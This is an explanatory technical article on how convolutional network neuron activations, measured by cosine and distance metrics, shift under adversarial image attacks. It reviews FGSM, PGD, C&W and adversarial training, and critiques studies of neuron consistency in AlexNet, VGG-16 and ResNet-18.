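# How Consistent Neuron Activations Stay Across the Layers of Convolutional Networks Under Adversarial Images

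## Neurons, adversarial images and the basic similarity measures

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by passing it through a stack of layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's output into a new set of numbers, called the layer's activations. The last layer gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. An adversarial image is one that someone has altered very slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make that answer wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described such images in 2014, and most image classifiers have proved vulnerable to them.

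The original and altered images are nearly identical, but the network puts them in different classes, so their activations must diverge somewhere between input and output. Anyone who has the network can look for where this happens by recording its activations at every layer. There are several ways to compare two lists of activations, though, and the same activations can look fairly well preserved under one measure and completely reversed under another.

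### What a convolutional layer computes

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe what happens next as a sliding operation. A small grid of weights, the kernel, moves across the input. At each stop the layer multiplies every weight by the input number under it and adds up the products. If the input consists of several grids, the kernel has one slice for each, and the sum runs over all the slices. The layer then adds a constant, the bias, and applies a nonlinear function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For filter number $k$, meaning one kernel with its bias, the output at row $i$ and column $j$ is

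$$Y^{(k)}_{i,j} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{c}\sum_{u}\sum_{v} F^{(k)}_{c,u,v}\, X_{c,\,i+u-1,\,j+v-1} + b^{(k)}\Big),$$

where $X_c$ is the $c$-th input grid, $F^{(k)}$ holds the weights and $b^{(k)}$ is the bias. The whole grid $Y^{(k)}$ is the filter's feature map.

Suppose a 3 × 3 filter on a greyscale image has weights of −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right, with a bias of zero. On a patch that is black (0) on the left and white (1) on the right, the sum is 3. On a patch of uniform grey it is 0. On a patch that is white on the left and black on the right it is −3, which ReLU turns into 0. So the feature map is high along edges where the image brightens from left to right, and zero on flat areas. The network learns weights like these during training rather than having them set by hand.

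A layer has many filters, for instance 64 or 512, and each output channel has its own kernel (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021). In *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) define the output of a neuron as one channel of a layer's feature map. A neuron in this sense is a filter applied at every position, rather than one cell of the grid.

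A feature map may still hold a thousand numbers, so one number per neuron is often more convenient. The average over all positions reflects how much of the map is active. The maximum reflects whether the filter's pattern occurs anywhere, which suits a neuron that works as a detector. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) used the maximum to examine one filter of a VGG-16 network (13 convolutional layers and 3 others) trained to recognise scenes. The filter's maximum activation was much higher on 1,000 images of aeroplanes than on 1,000 images without them, although the training data contained no labels for objects.

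Often the network already includes a step that reduces each feature map to a single number. In *Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks*, Steinberg and Munro (2022) attacked a ResNet-18, a network with shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. Its last convolutional block produces 512 feature maps of 4 × 4 cells, and a pooling step turns them into 512 numbers before the final linear classifier.

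Reducing a map to one number loses the positions of its values. Suppose a 2 × 2 map has a 4 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and an attack moves the 4 to the bottom right. The average is still 1 and the maximum is still 4. Zhang and colleagues compare maps cell by cell, which shows that two of the four cells changed.

*Dive into Deep Learning* cautions against treating each neuron as the detector of a nameable thing, because training makes channels useful together, so a feature may lie in a combination of several channels. This is one reason to compare whole vectors of activations, with one entry per neuron, as well as single neurons.

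### Adversarial images and how attackers make them

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, call an unmodified image from the dataset a clean image and every product of an attack an adversarial image, whether or not it fools the network. Steinberg and Munro keep only the pairs of clean and adversarial images where the attack worked, which for the weakest of their three attacks meant 7,710 of 9,267 images. An average over all adversarial images includes some that the network still labels correctly, and these probably make the activations look steadier than they are under successful attacks.

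Every attack has to keep its change to the image small. The most common limit is that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, often 8/255, which is eight steps on the 0–255 scale of a digital image. Another limit is on the Euclidean length of the whole change, which permits a big change to a few pixels. Carlini and Wagner (2016) note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that neither measure matches human perception perfectly.

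The standard attacks all rely on gradients. A network has a loss $L(f(x), y)$, which is high when its output $f(x)$ for image $x$ fits the label $y$ badly. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how the loss changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to adjust the image.

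Projected gradient descent (PGD) does so in many small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argue that it is about the strongest attack open to anyone who works from gradients alone. In the notation of Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, the untargeted form, which accepts any wrong class, is

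$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x^t} L(f(x^{t}), y))\big),$$

and the targeted form, which aims for a chosen wrong class $y_t$, is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^{t} - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x^t} L(f(x^{t}), y_t))\big).$$

The sign function keeps only whether each pixel should go up or down, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The plus sign moves the image away from its original class $y$, and the minus sign moves it towards the target class. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ brings any pixel that has changed by more than $\epsilon$ back within that limit. Su and colleagues use $\epsilon = 8/255$, $\alpha = 2/255$ and ten steps, so a pixel reaches the limit after four steps in the same direction, and the projection undoes any further step outwards.

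The other three standard attacks need a sentence each:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one step of full size, $x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$.
- The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin and colleagues, repeats that step at a smaller size and clips every pixel back to within $\epsilon$ of its original value each time.
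- The C&W attack, by Carlini and Wagner, looks for the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that works by minimising $\|\delta\| + c \cdot g(x+\delta)$, where $g$ is zero or below exactly when the network chooses the target class.

Under a per-pixel limit, BIM and PGD differ only in their starting point, because PGD's projection is the same operation as BIM's clipping. BIM starts from the clean image, while Mądry and colleagues start PGD from random points within the limit. Su and colleagues' version of PGD also starts from the clean image.

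In its basic setting, C&W stops pushing once the target class scores slightly higher than the others, whereas PGD keeps perturbing the image up to its allowed limit. C&W should therefore displace activations less, but this would reflect how the attack works rather than greater resistance by the network.

The choice of target class also matters. Carlini and Wagner distinguish between a random target, the easiest one to reach and the hardest. Kurakin and colleagues pick the class that the network rates least likely, because many of the classes in ImageNet, which usually has 1,000, barely differ, and an untargeted attack may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. Similar activations after such an attack are little evidence of stability, because the two breeds had similar activations to begin with.

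### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues write it as a contest between two optimisations:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big].$$

The inner part is the attack, which looks for the allowed perturbation $\delta$ with the highest loss under the current weights $\theta$. The outer part is ordinary training on the result. Each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current network, then updates the weights on the attacked images with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used a mixture of half clean loss and half FGSM loss, which needs less computation. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this reduced their network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, the best network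 of Mądry and colleagues classified only 46% of images correctly under a much stronger attack.

Adversarially trained networks are a useful comparison for studying activations. If one correctly labels an adversarial image of a cat, either the attack never pushed its activations off the cat side of the final classifier, or later layers moved them back. Comparing it with an ordinary network of the same architecture separates the effects of the training from those of the architecture.

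### Class means, cosine similarity and normalised distance

Let $h_i$ be the activation vector of image $i$ at some layer, and let class $c$ contain $n_c$ images. The class mean is the average

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i \in c} h_i .$$

The global mean $\mu_G$ is the average of all class means. If the classes are of equal size, it is also the average over all images. Subtracting it from a class mean $\mu_c$ gives the centred class mean $\mu_c - \mu_G$, which describes how that class differs from the rest.

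Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Length has no effect, so if every activation doubles, the cosine between the old and new vectors is still 1. A ReLU leaves no negative activations, so the raw cosine cannot fall below zero. It also tends to be high for unrelated images, because some neurons are active on nearly every image.

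Euclidean distance $\|u-v\|$ does depend on length, and also on the layer. The layers that Steinberg and Munro compared hold between 10 and 65,536 numbers, so raw distances from them have no common scale. They therefore divide by a typical distance at the same layer:

$$d_\ell(x, x') = \frac{\|h_\ell(x) - h_\ell(x')\|}{N_\ell},$$

where $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation vector of the clean image at layer $\ell$, $x'$ is the adversarial version, and $N_\ell$ is the average distance between two clean images. For $N_\ell$ they used every pair among 9,267 images, nearly 43 million pairs. A result of 1 means that the attack has moved the image as far as two clean images usually lie apart. They rescale cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine, in the same way.

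Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019), in *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, also report a normalised Euclidean distance, but they divide by the number of elements $n$ in the feature map. The two measures are easy to confuse but behave differently. If an attack changes every element by 0.1, the Euclidean distance is $0.1\sqrt{n}$, and dividing by $n$ leaves $0.1/\sqrt{n}$. That is about 0.0004 for a layer of 65,536 elements and 0.0044 for one of 512, so the same change per element gives a distance about eleven times as large in the smaller layer. Since late layers are usually smaller, part of any rise in this distance towards the output comes from dividing by $n$.

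### A worked example with three neurons

Suppose a layer has three neurons. Over clean images, the class mean is (8, 1, 3) for cats and (1, 7, 3) for trucks. The third neuron is equally active for both, so it does not help distinguish them. An attacker perturbs the cat images towards the truck class, and their mean becomes (3, 6, 3).

The dot product of attacked cats and clean cats is 3·8 + 6·1 + 3·3 = 39. The lengths of the two vectors are 7.35 and 8.60, so the cosine is 39/63.2 = 0.62. With clean trucks, the dot product is 54 and the cosine is 0.96. The activations for attacked cats are therefore very similar to those for clean trucks, and still somewhat similar to those for clean cats. For comparison, the cosine between clean cats and clean trucks is 0.36.

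Centring the vectors subtracts the average of the two clean class means, (4.5, 4, 3), from each one. This leaves (3.5, −3, 0) for cats, (−3.5, 3, 0) for trucks and (−1.5, 2, 0) for the attacked cats. The attacked cats' cosine similarity becomes −0.98 with the clean cats and 0.98 with the trucks.

| Measure | Attacked cats and clean cats | Attacked cats and clean trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.62 | 0.96 |
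| Cosine after centring | −0.98 | 0.98 |
| Euclidean distance | 7.07 | 2.24 |
| Distance divided by the clean cat–truck distance (9.22) | 0.77 | 0.24 |

Centring therefore changes the result for the same activations from "somewhat similar to cats" to "almost the exact opposite of cats". Much of the leftover similarity came from what cats and trucks share, especially the third neuron, which centring removes. The raw cosine measures how much of the overall pattern survives, while the centred cosine shows which class the pattern leans towards, relative to the average.

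The centred cosines make the change look larger than it is, for two reasons. First, with only two classes, the centred means are always exact opposites, so each of the values −0.98 and 0.98 follows from the other. With ten equally separated classes, the cosine between two centred class means is −1/9, and an attacked mean could match one class closely without becoming the opposite of another. Second, cosine does not measure how far the mean has moved. The mean of the attacked cats has moved 76% of the way from the cat mean to the truck mean, measured along the line between them. A mean on that line at 55%, just past the midpoint, would already have a centred cosine of 1 with trucks.

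The choice of mean to subtract also matters. Su and colleagues subtract the clean global mean from both clean and attacked activations when they check how far attacked images are from the clean classes. Subtracting each set's own mean instead removes any shift that affects all attacked images equally. This is fine for comparing how the classes are arranged, but it is misleading when judging whether the activations moved.

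### When a class mean hides the movement

The cat and truck example compares averages to measure class-level consistency, or how similar a layer's activation statistics for a class are on clean and adversarial images. Image-level similarity instead compares the activations of each clean image with those of its own adversarial version, then averages the results over images.

A second example, with two neurons, shows how far class-level and per-image similarity can diverge. Two clean images of the same class both have activations (5, 5). An attack moves one to (9, 1) and the other to (1, 9). These changes cancel in the average, so the class mean stays at (5, 5) and the class-level cosine is exactly 1. Yet each image's activations have moved a distance of 5.66, and their cosine with the original activations is only 50/(7.07 · 9.06) = 0.78.

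With Euclidean distance, the shift of a class mean can understate how far the images moved on average, but it can't overstate it. The shift of the mean is the average of the image shifts, and the length of an average is never greater than the average length. A large shift in the class mean therefore shows that the images moved far on average, but they can also move far when the mean stays the same. Reporting the spread of a class alongside its mean fixes much of this problem. In the example, it would distinguish the clean images, which have no spread, from the attacked ones, which have a lot.

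Image-level similarity is also limited, because it measures how far an image moves but not where it ends up. An image of a white cat may move a long way and end up among the black cats, or move a shorter way and end up among the trucks. Dividing by a typical distance between clean images puts the movement in proportion, but only comparing the image with the classes shows where it has gone.

Some studies combine image-level and class-level comparison. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024) computes the cosine similarity between each image's clean and attacked activation maps, then reports the mean and standard deviation for each pair of original and target class. Because the similarity is computed for each image before averaging, movements in opposite directions do not cancel out. Other measures count how many neurons two sets share, or compare the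 pattern of similarities among many images (representational similarity analysis), instead of comparing individual vectors.

### Which class an adversarial image belongs to

Computing class means over adversarial images requires assigning each image to a class. A cat image that the network classifies as a truck could count toward the mean for cats, its original class, or for trucks, its predicted class. In a successful targeted attack, the predicted class is the target class.

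Grouping by original class shows what happened to the cats, but untargeted attacks may scatter them. If half end up at the truck mean (1, 7, 3) and half at a bird mean of (1, 1, 9), their average is (1, 4, 6). This average is misleading because none of the images are in that intermediate state.

Grouping by predicted class avoids this but creates two new problems. The groups are unequal in size, and Su and colleagues note that some can be empty on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The grouping is also somewhat circular near the output, because the network calculates the label "truck" from the late activations, so we would expect those activations to be somewhat truck-like. Su and colleagues reply that the images need not be close to the truck mean, because an untargeted attack only pushes an image away from its true class, without fixing where it ends up. Their reply is reasonable, since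 the predicted class is the one with the highest score, and an image can score highest for "truck" while quite far from the truck mean. Still, agreement with the predicted class is better evidence in an early layer than in the last one.

Targeted attacks solve the balance problem. Su and colleagues attack in a circle, each class towards the next one on the list and the last towards the first, so that every class loses and gains the same number of images. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, take ten unlikely targets for each image and then measure against both classes:

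$$r_1 = \frac{\bar d(\text{adversarial image},\ \text{original class})}{\bar d(\text{original class},\ \text{original class})}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{\bar d(\text{adversarial image},\ \text{target class})}{\bar d(\text{original class},\ \text{target class})}.$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average Euclidean distance to, or between, the activations of clean images. If the attack had no effect on a layer, both ratios would average 1. A rise in $r_1$ means the image has moved away from its own class, and a fall in $r_2$ means it has moved closer to the target. An image could move away from its own class without moving closer to the target, and a single similarity score would not show this.

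### Why the comparison needs random noise

Any change to an image alters the activations, even random noise. If the cosine at some layer falls from 1 to 0.9 under attack, the drop might come from the specific direction of the perturbation or just from the pixels being different. To separate these effects, one adds random noise of equal size to the same clean images and computes the same measure. Only the difference between the two results is due to the perturbation's direction.

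Goodfellow and colleagues explain why the difference should be large. Before the ReLU, a neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum $w \cdot x$, and a perturbation $\eta$ changes it by $w \cdot \eta$. If each input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the contributions all have the same sign and add up to $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. If each input instead moves up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, the contributions largely cancel, and the change is typically about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$ when the weights are of similar size. The aligned change is then larger by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 5 for a 3 × 3 filter on a colour image (27 inputs) and about 55 for a weighted sum of all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Neurons in deeper layers depend on more of the image, so on this linear reasoning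 the gap between attack and noise should widen with depth.

Experiments on networks' final classifications are consistent with this. Kurakin and colleagues report that networks misclassify adversarial images far more often than noisy ones, even when the noise is much larger. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks with random noise instead of adversarial perturbations, and these networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM images, compared with 17.9% after adversarial training.

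The noise and the attack are only roughly equal in size. Su and colleagues use Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to match an attack that may change each pixel by at most 8/255. About a third of the noisy pixels change by more than the attack allows, and the overall length of the noise is at least about as great as that of the attack. If anything, the noise is the larger disturbance. This makes the test fair, because a measure that hardly changes under this noise but falls sharply under PGD is responding to the direction of the perturbation. Steinberg and Munro compare three attacks with each other but not with noise, so their distances give the total displacement at each layer but don't show how much of it random noise would have caused.

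## Whether a neuron keeps responding to the same classes: AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18

Researchers often identify what a neuron does by collecting the images that activate it most and looking for what they share. If most of the images show birds' heads, they call the neuron a bird-head detector. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the preprint in which Szegedy and colleagues first described adversarial images, also questioned whether networks keep separate meanings in separate neurons. *Network Dissection* (2017) supported the view that they do. It automatically matched neurons to nameable concepts and found that the matches depend on looking at single neurons. Rotating the activation space, which mixes neurons together, can destroy the matches without making the network worse at telling classes apart.

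In the same year, Dong and colleagues tested whether such labels survive an attack. This early work used three ImageNet classifiers that are now old: AlexNet (a network with five convolutional layers), VGG-16 and ResNet-18. They decided that neurons stop responding to the objects in an attacked image, rather than still responding but not distinctly enough for the network to give the right answer. They concluded that neurons "do not truly detect semantic objects/parts". Their data show large changes but don't fully support this conclusion.

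### Half a million attacked images

The experiment started from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet's 2012 competition set. For each image, Dong and colleagues took the ten classes that the networks rated least likely on average, and made one adversarial image for each of these targets. That gives 500,000 adversarial images. Each one minimises

$$\lambda\, d(x, x^*) + \sum_{i=1}^{3} \ell\big(\mathbf{1}_{y^*}, f^{(i)}(x^*)\big),$$

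where $x$ is the clean image, $x^*$ the adversarial one, $d$ the Euclidean distance between them and $\ell$ the loss of network $i$ for the target class $y^*$. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the size of the change matters. Attacking all three networks jointly favours perturbations that work on networks in general over ones that exploit the quirks of a single network.

After the attack, no network gave the correct label for more than 0.32% of the images. The original class was still among the five highest-scoring classes for 20% of the images with ResNet-18, 11% with VGG-16 and 3% with AlexNet.

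For each neuron, Dong and colleagues then collected the top 1% of images by activation (500 clean and 5,000 adversarial). For one neuron in VGG-16's last pooling layer, the top clean images show birds' heads. The top adversarial images show all sorts of objects, and the network labels most of these images as birds. Adversarial images made from photographs of real birds activate the neuron less.

### Scoring a neuron's favourite classes

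To go beyond examples, Dong and colleagues needed a score for how specific a neuron's preferences are. Let $p_j$ be the share of a neuron's top clean images that belong to class $j$. Simply measuring how spread out these shares are would treat a neuron for ten breeds of dog like a neuron for ten unrelated things. They therefore used WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree by meaning, and gave each pair of classes a weight based on the number of steps $d$ between them:

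$$C_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{d(w_i,w_j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad LC = p^{T} C\, p .$$

LC stands for the level and consistency of what the neuron responds to. The experiments use $\sigma = 1$, which gives a class a weight of 1 with itself, 0.135 with a sibling two steps away and 0.0003 with a class four steps away, so in practice only siblings count as related.

The same weights allow a comparison between clean and attacked images. Let $q$ hold the shares of *original* classes among the neuron's top adversarial images, and $\tilde q$ the shares of *target* classes. Then

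$$CS_1 = \frac{p^{T}Cq}{\sqrt{p^{T}Cp}\,\sqrt{q^{T}Cq}}, \qquad CS_2 = \frac{p^{T}C\tilde q}{\sqrt{p^{T}Cp}\,\sqrt{\tilde q^{T}C\tilde q}} .$$

$CS_1$ is high if the neuron still responds most strongly to images that show its usual classes. $CS_2$ is high if it responds most strongly to images that the attack has pushed towards those classes, whatever the images actually show.

Suppose there are three classes: two kinds of cat that are siblings in WordNet, and a bus, far from both. A neuron's top clean images are 60% the first cat and 40% the second, so $p = (0.6, 0.4, 0)$ and LC is 0.36 + 0.16 + 2 · 0.6 · 0.4 · 0.135 = 0.585. Under attack, 80% of its top images are buses pushed towards a cat class and 20% are cats pushed towards the bus class. That could give $q = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8)$ and $\tilde q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, so $CS_1$ is 0.18 and $CS_2$ is 0.95. The neuron, which responded most strongly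 to pictures of cats before the attack, now responds most strongly to pictures that the network labels as cats.

Real LC scores are much lower than in this example. Each class has only 50 validation images, so a neuron's top 500 must come from at least ten classes. Even if those were ten sibling classes, LC would be only 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.135 = 0.22. A neuron that clearly responds most strongly to birds scored 0.17, close to that maximum, and one that responds most strongly to yellow objects scored 0.05.

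LC agrees fairly well with human judgement. Five volunteers each compared 2,000 pairs of VGG-16 neurons, looking at the nine images that most activated each neuron, and picked the neuron that more consistently represented a higher-level concept. They agreed with LC on 83.65% to 88.6% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Because the volunteers saw only these top images, the result supports LC as a description of those images but is not evidence of how the neurons behave under attack.

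In all three networks, $CS_1$ falls and $CS_2$ rises as LC increases. The images that most strongly activate class-specific neurons change to images of other classes. What activates colour and texture neurons changes less.

The fall in $CS_1$ comes partly from how the measure is defined. Dong and colleagues write that $CS_1$ and $CS_2$ can't both be high, which is true only of neurons with narrow preferences. If a neuron's top images come equally from all classes, both on clean images and under attack, then $p$, $q$ and $\tilde q$ are identical and both similarities equal 1. A broad neuron can therefore score well on $CS_1$ without detecting anything reliably. Breadth can't explain why $CS_2$ rises with LC, so that rise is more convincing than the fall in $CS_1$.

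The trend with LC may also be largely a trend with depth. The curves can't separate the two because they pool neurons from every convolutional layer, and object-specific neurons sit mostly near the end. In the VGG-16 scene classifier of *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, for example, the last convolutional layer matched the most object classes.

### How far the whole layer moves

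Dong and colleagues also compared full activation vectors in the last convolutional layer. They used the distance ratios from the previous section, $r_1$ for the original class and $r_2$ for the target class, where 1 means no effect.

| Network | $r_1$, original network | $r_1$, after adversarial training | $r_2$, original network | $r_2$, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.07 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
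| VGG-16 | 1.26 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.34 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

In the original networks, attacked images move away from their own class and towards the target. In AlexNet, however, they barely move away from their own class by this measure, even though the attack works just as well there.

The ratios alone don't show which class an attacked image ends up nearer to, because $r_1$ is relative to distances within a class and $r_2$ to distances between classes. For ResNet-18, the attacked image is nearer to the target class only if clean images of different classes are less than about 1.34/0.76 = 1.76 times as far apart as images of the same class. For AlexNet, the limit is 1.34 times. Dong and colleagues do not report how these two distances compare.

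Another of their tests suggests that an attacked image's activations move towards the target class but often remain unusual for it, most of all in ResNet-18. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class's activations and checked how probable each image's activations were under the class the network predicted. A randomly chosen clean image fitted its predicted class better than a randomly chosen adversarial image did in 82% of comparisons for AlexNet, 85% for VGG-16 and 93% for ResNet-18. These results cover only one layer, and finding where the movement begins requires measuring distances to class means at earlier layers.

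### Training neurons to stay consistent

Ordinary adversarial training rewards the right answer on an attacked image and leaves the network free to reach it by any route. Dong and colleagues added a term that acts on the activations directly:

$$L = \alpha\,\ell(\mathbf{1}_y, f(x)) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\mathbf{1}_y, f(x^*)) + \beta\,\|\phi(x) - \phi(x^*)\|_2^2 .$$

The first two terms are the usual losses on the clean and adversarial images, weighted equally ($\alpha = 0.5$). The third, the consistency loss, penalises the squared distance between the two images' activations $\phi$ in the last convolutional layer, with $\beta = 0.1$. During training, the adversarial image came from ten small gradient steps towards a target class.

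After this training, $r_1$ drops to almost exactly 1. $CS_1$ stays high and $CS_2$ stays low, even for class-specific neurons. $r_2$ remains below 1, so either attacked images still move somewhat towards the target, or they have drifted towards the middle of the space, which would bring them closer to every class.

These results probably overstate how consistent the trained networks' neurons are. Dong and colleagues appear to have tested these networks on the same 500,000 images, which they had made to fool the original networks. The trained ResNet-18 classified 46.4% of those images correctly. Under new FGSM attacks on this network, its accuracy was 20.7% when each pixel could change by 1 on the 0–255 scale, and 3.6% when it could change by 5. Its neurons can hardly have responded as consistently under the stronger attack as they did to the old images.

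### The 2019 follow-up

Two years later Dong and colleagues published a shorter study of the same three architectures with new measures and new attacks. They defined the consistency between a neuron $n$ and a concept $c$ as a probability,

$$consis(n,c) = \Pr(x \text{ contains } c \mid x \text{ activates } n),$$

and combined the values for all concepts with the same WordNet formula as LC. They computed the result once over ImageNet validation images and once over untargeted FGSM versions of them.

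The name is a little misleading, because the score measures how concentrated a neuron's responses are under one condition and doesn't compare two conditions. A neuron that switched completely from birds to buses would keep the same score. But a lower score does mean that the neuron responds to a wider mixture of things than before.

The second measure came from *Network Dissection*, which uses a dataset called Broden. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, describe Broden as 60,000 photographs with labels on individual pixels for over a thousand concepts, such as objects, parts, materials and colours. The scoring procedure, set out in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), is to run the neuron on every Broden image, keep the positions with the top 0.5% of its activations, and enlarge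 the resulting mask to the size of the image. The neuron counts as a detector for a concept if the overlap between this mask and the concept's labelled pixels exceeds 4% of the area the two cover together. For the attacked version, Dong and colleagues used an iterated attack towards each image's least likely class.

| Network | *consis*, clean | *consis*, attacked | Object-aligned neurons, clean | Object-aligned neurons, attacked |
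|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0162 | 0.0116 | 17.2% | 10.2% |
| AlexNet, adversarially trained | 0.0161 | 0.0121 | 16.4% | 11.3% |
| VGG-16 | 0.0296 | 0.0187 | 34.6% | 6.4% |
| VGG-16, adversarially trained | 0.0287 | 0.0220 | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.0261 | 0.0133 | 33.8% | 6.1% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 0.0251 | 0.0206 | 33.8% | 6.8% |

The percentages for VGG-16 fit a layer of 512 neurons, in which case the attack cuts the number of object detectors from 177 to 33. The adversarially trained network has slightly fewer detectors on clean images (158) but many more under attack (89).

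Adversarial training makes ResNet-18's *consis* score much steadier under attack, but barely raises its share of object-aligned neurons, from 6.1% to 6.8%. This is probably because training and the *consis* test both used single-step FGSM images, while the Broden test used a stronger attack with many steps. ResNet-18's neurons may have become consistent mainly against the kind of attack used in training.

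The attack also removes texture detectors. In VGG-16 their share falls from 11.9% to 2.9%, nearly as steep a drop as for objects, and in ResNet-18 from 12.7% to 4.3%. Only AlexNet keeps most of them. This is hard to reconcile with the 2017 account, in which less class-specific neurons keep their preferences. A better explanation may be that a neuron's layer matters more than the type of concept it detects, so that texture neurons late in the network are as vulnerable as object neurons in the same layer.

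Training raises the share of texture detectors on clean images in all three networks, from 12.7% to 21.3% in ResNet-18, for example. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, found the same shift with standard adversarial training, which has no consistency loss. Their adversarially trained GoogLeNet had 34% more texture detectors and twice as many colour detectors as the ordinary GoogLeNet, but 20% fewer object detectors. Their adversarially trained AlexNet had 30 fewer dog detectors and 40 more sky detectors than the ordinary AlexNet. Some of the added consistency therefore probably comes from neurons switching to simpler patterns that are harder to disturb, rather than from neurons detecting the same objects better.

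### What the training costs in accuracy

The 2017 paper reports that top-5 accuracy on clean images fell by 1% to 4%. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five highest scores. Top-1 accuracy, which counts only the highest-scoring class, fell further. The training in the follow-up reduced clean-image accuracy much more for AlexNet and ResNet-18.

| Network | Top-1 loss, 2017 | Top-5 loss, 2017 | Top-1 loss, 2019 | Top-5 loss, 2019 |
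|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4.64 | 3.89 | 10.66 | 9.37 |
| VGG-16 | 5.39 | 3.72 | 5.60 | 3.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.14 | 1.38 | 12.29 | 9.25 |

The losses are in percentage points. The 2019 figures are closer to the accuracy loss adversarial training usually causes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same architecture and found an average top-1 accuracy loss of 8.5 points.

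### Do the neurons detect objects?

Much of the agreement with the target class follows from the attack having worked. In ResNet-18, the final linear classifier works directly on the last layer's averaged feature maps, so an attack can raise the score for "bird" only by raising the activations of neurons that count towards "bird" or lowering those of neurons that count against it. Finding that late bird neurons respond to attacked buses therefore adds little to the fact that the network now labels those buses as birds. The argument is weaker for AlexNet and VGG-16 because they have three fully connected layers between the last feature maps and the output. Mikriukov and colleagues' results also fit this argument. They found that in late layers, the components of the change in activations depended mostly on the target class and little on the original one.

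The choice of targets makes the switch look more complete than it might otherwise be. Each bird photograph in the 2017 set has ten targets that the networks rated very unlikely for it, so an attack from one kind of bird to another hardly ever occurs. Such an attack might leave a bird-head neuron fully active. The least likely targets show how far preferences can move, but give little indication of how far a typical untargeted attack moves them.

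Taking the top 1% has a similar effect. The 5,000 images selected from 500,000 may be mostly those where the attack activated the neuron most strongly, even if the neuron still responds to most attacked birds, only somewhat less. The selection also makes neurons look more selective on clean images than they are. Gale and colleagues examined an AlexNet neuron for which 59 of the top 60 images showed monarch butterflies. Those 59 were only 5% of the monarch images in their set, and 72 others didn't activate the neuron at all. Including lower-ranked images helps. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for separating the concepts that one neuron may respond to, notes that a larger selection may capture more of them. In the 2017 experiment, then, some of the contrast between a "bird detector" on clean images and its mixed responses under attack came from the selection. Dong and colleagues may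 be right that the neuron is not a true detector, but clean images alone could support that conclusion.

The same effect can also be read as neurons remaining detectors for the same things but being fooled by the attack. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* attacked a photograph of a ski resort until the network labelled it a bedroom. Activity fell in the neurons for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in those for beds and sofas. The paper describes this as an attack that fools object detectors. On clean images, removing the 20 most important of the layer's 512 neurons for a scene class cut accuracy at telling that class from the rest to 53% on average, where chance is 50%. This is causal evidence that these neurons carry most of the information the network uses to recognise the class, though an attacker can activate them with the wrong input.

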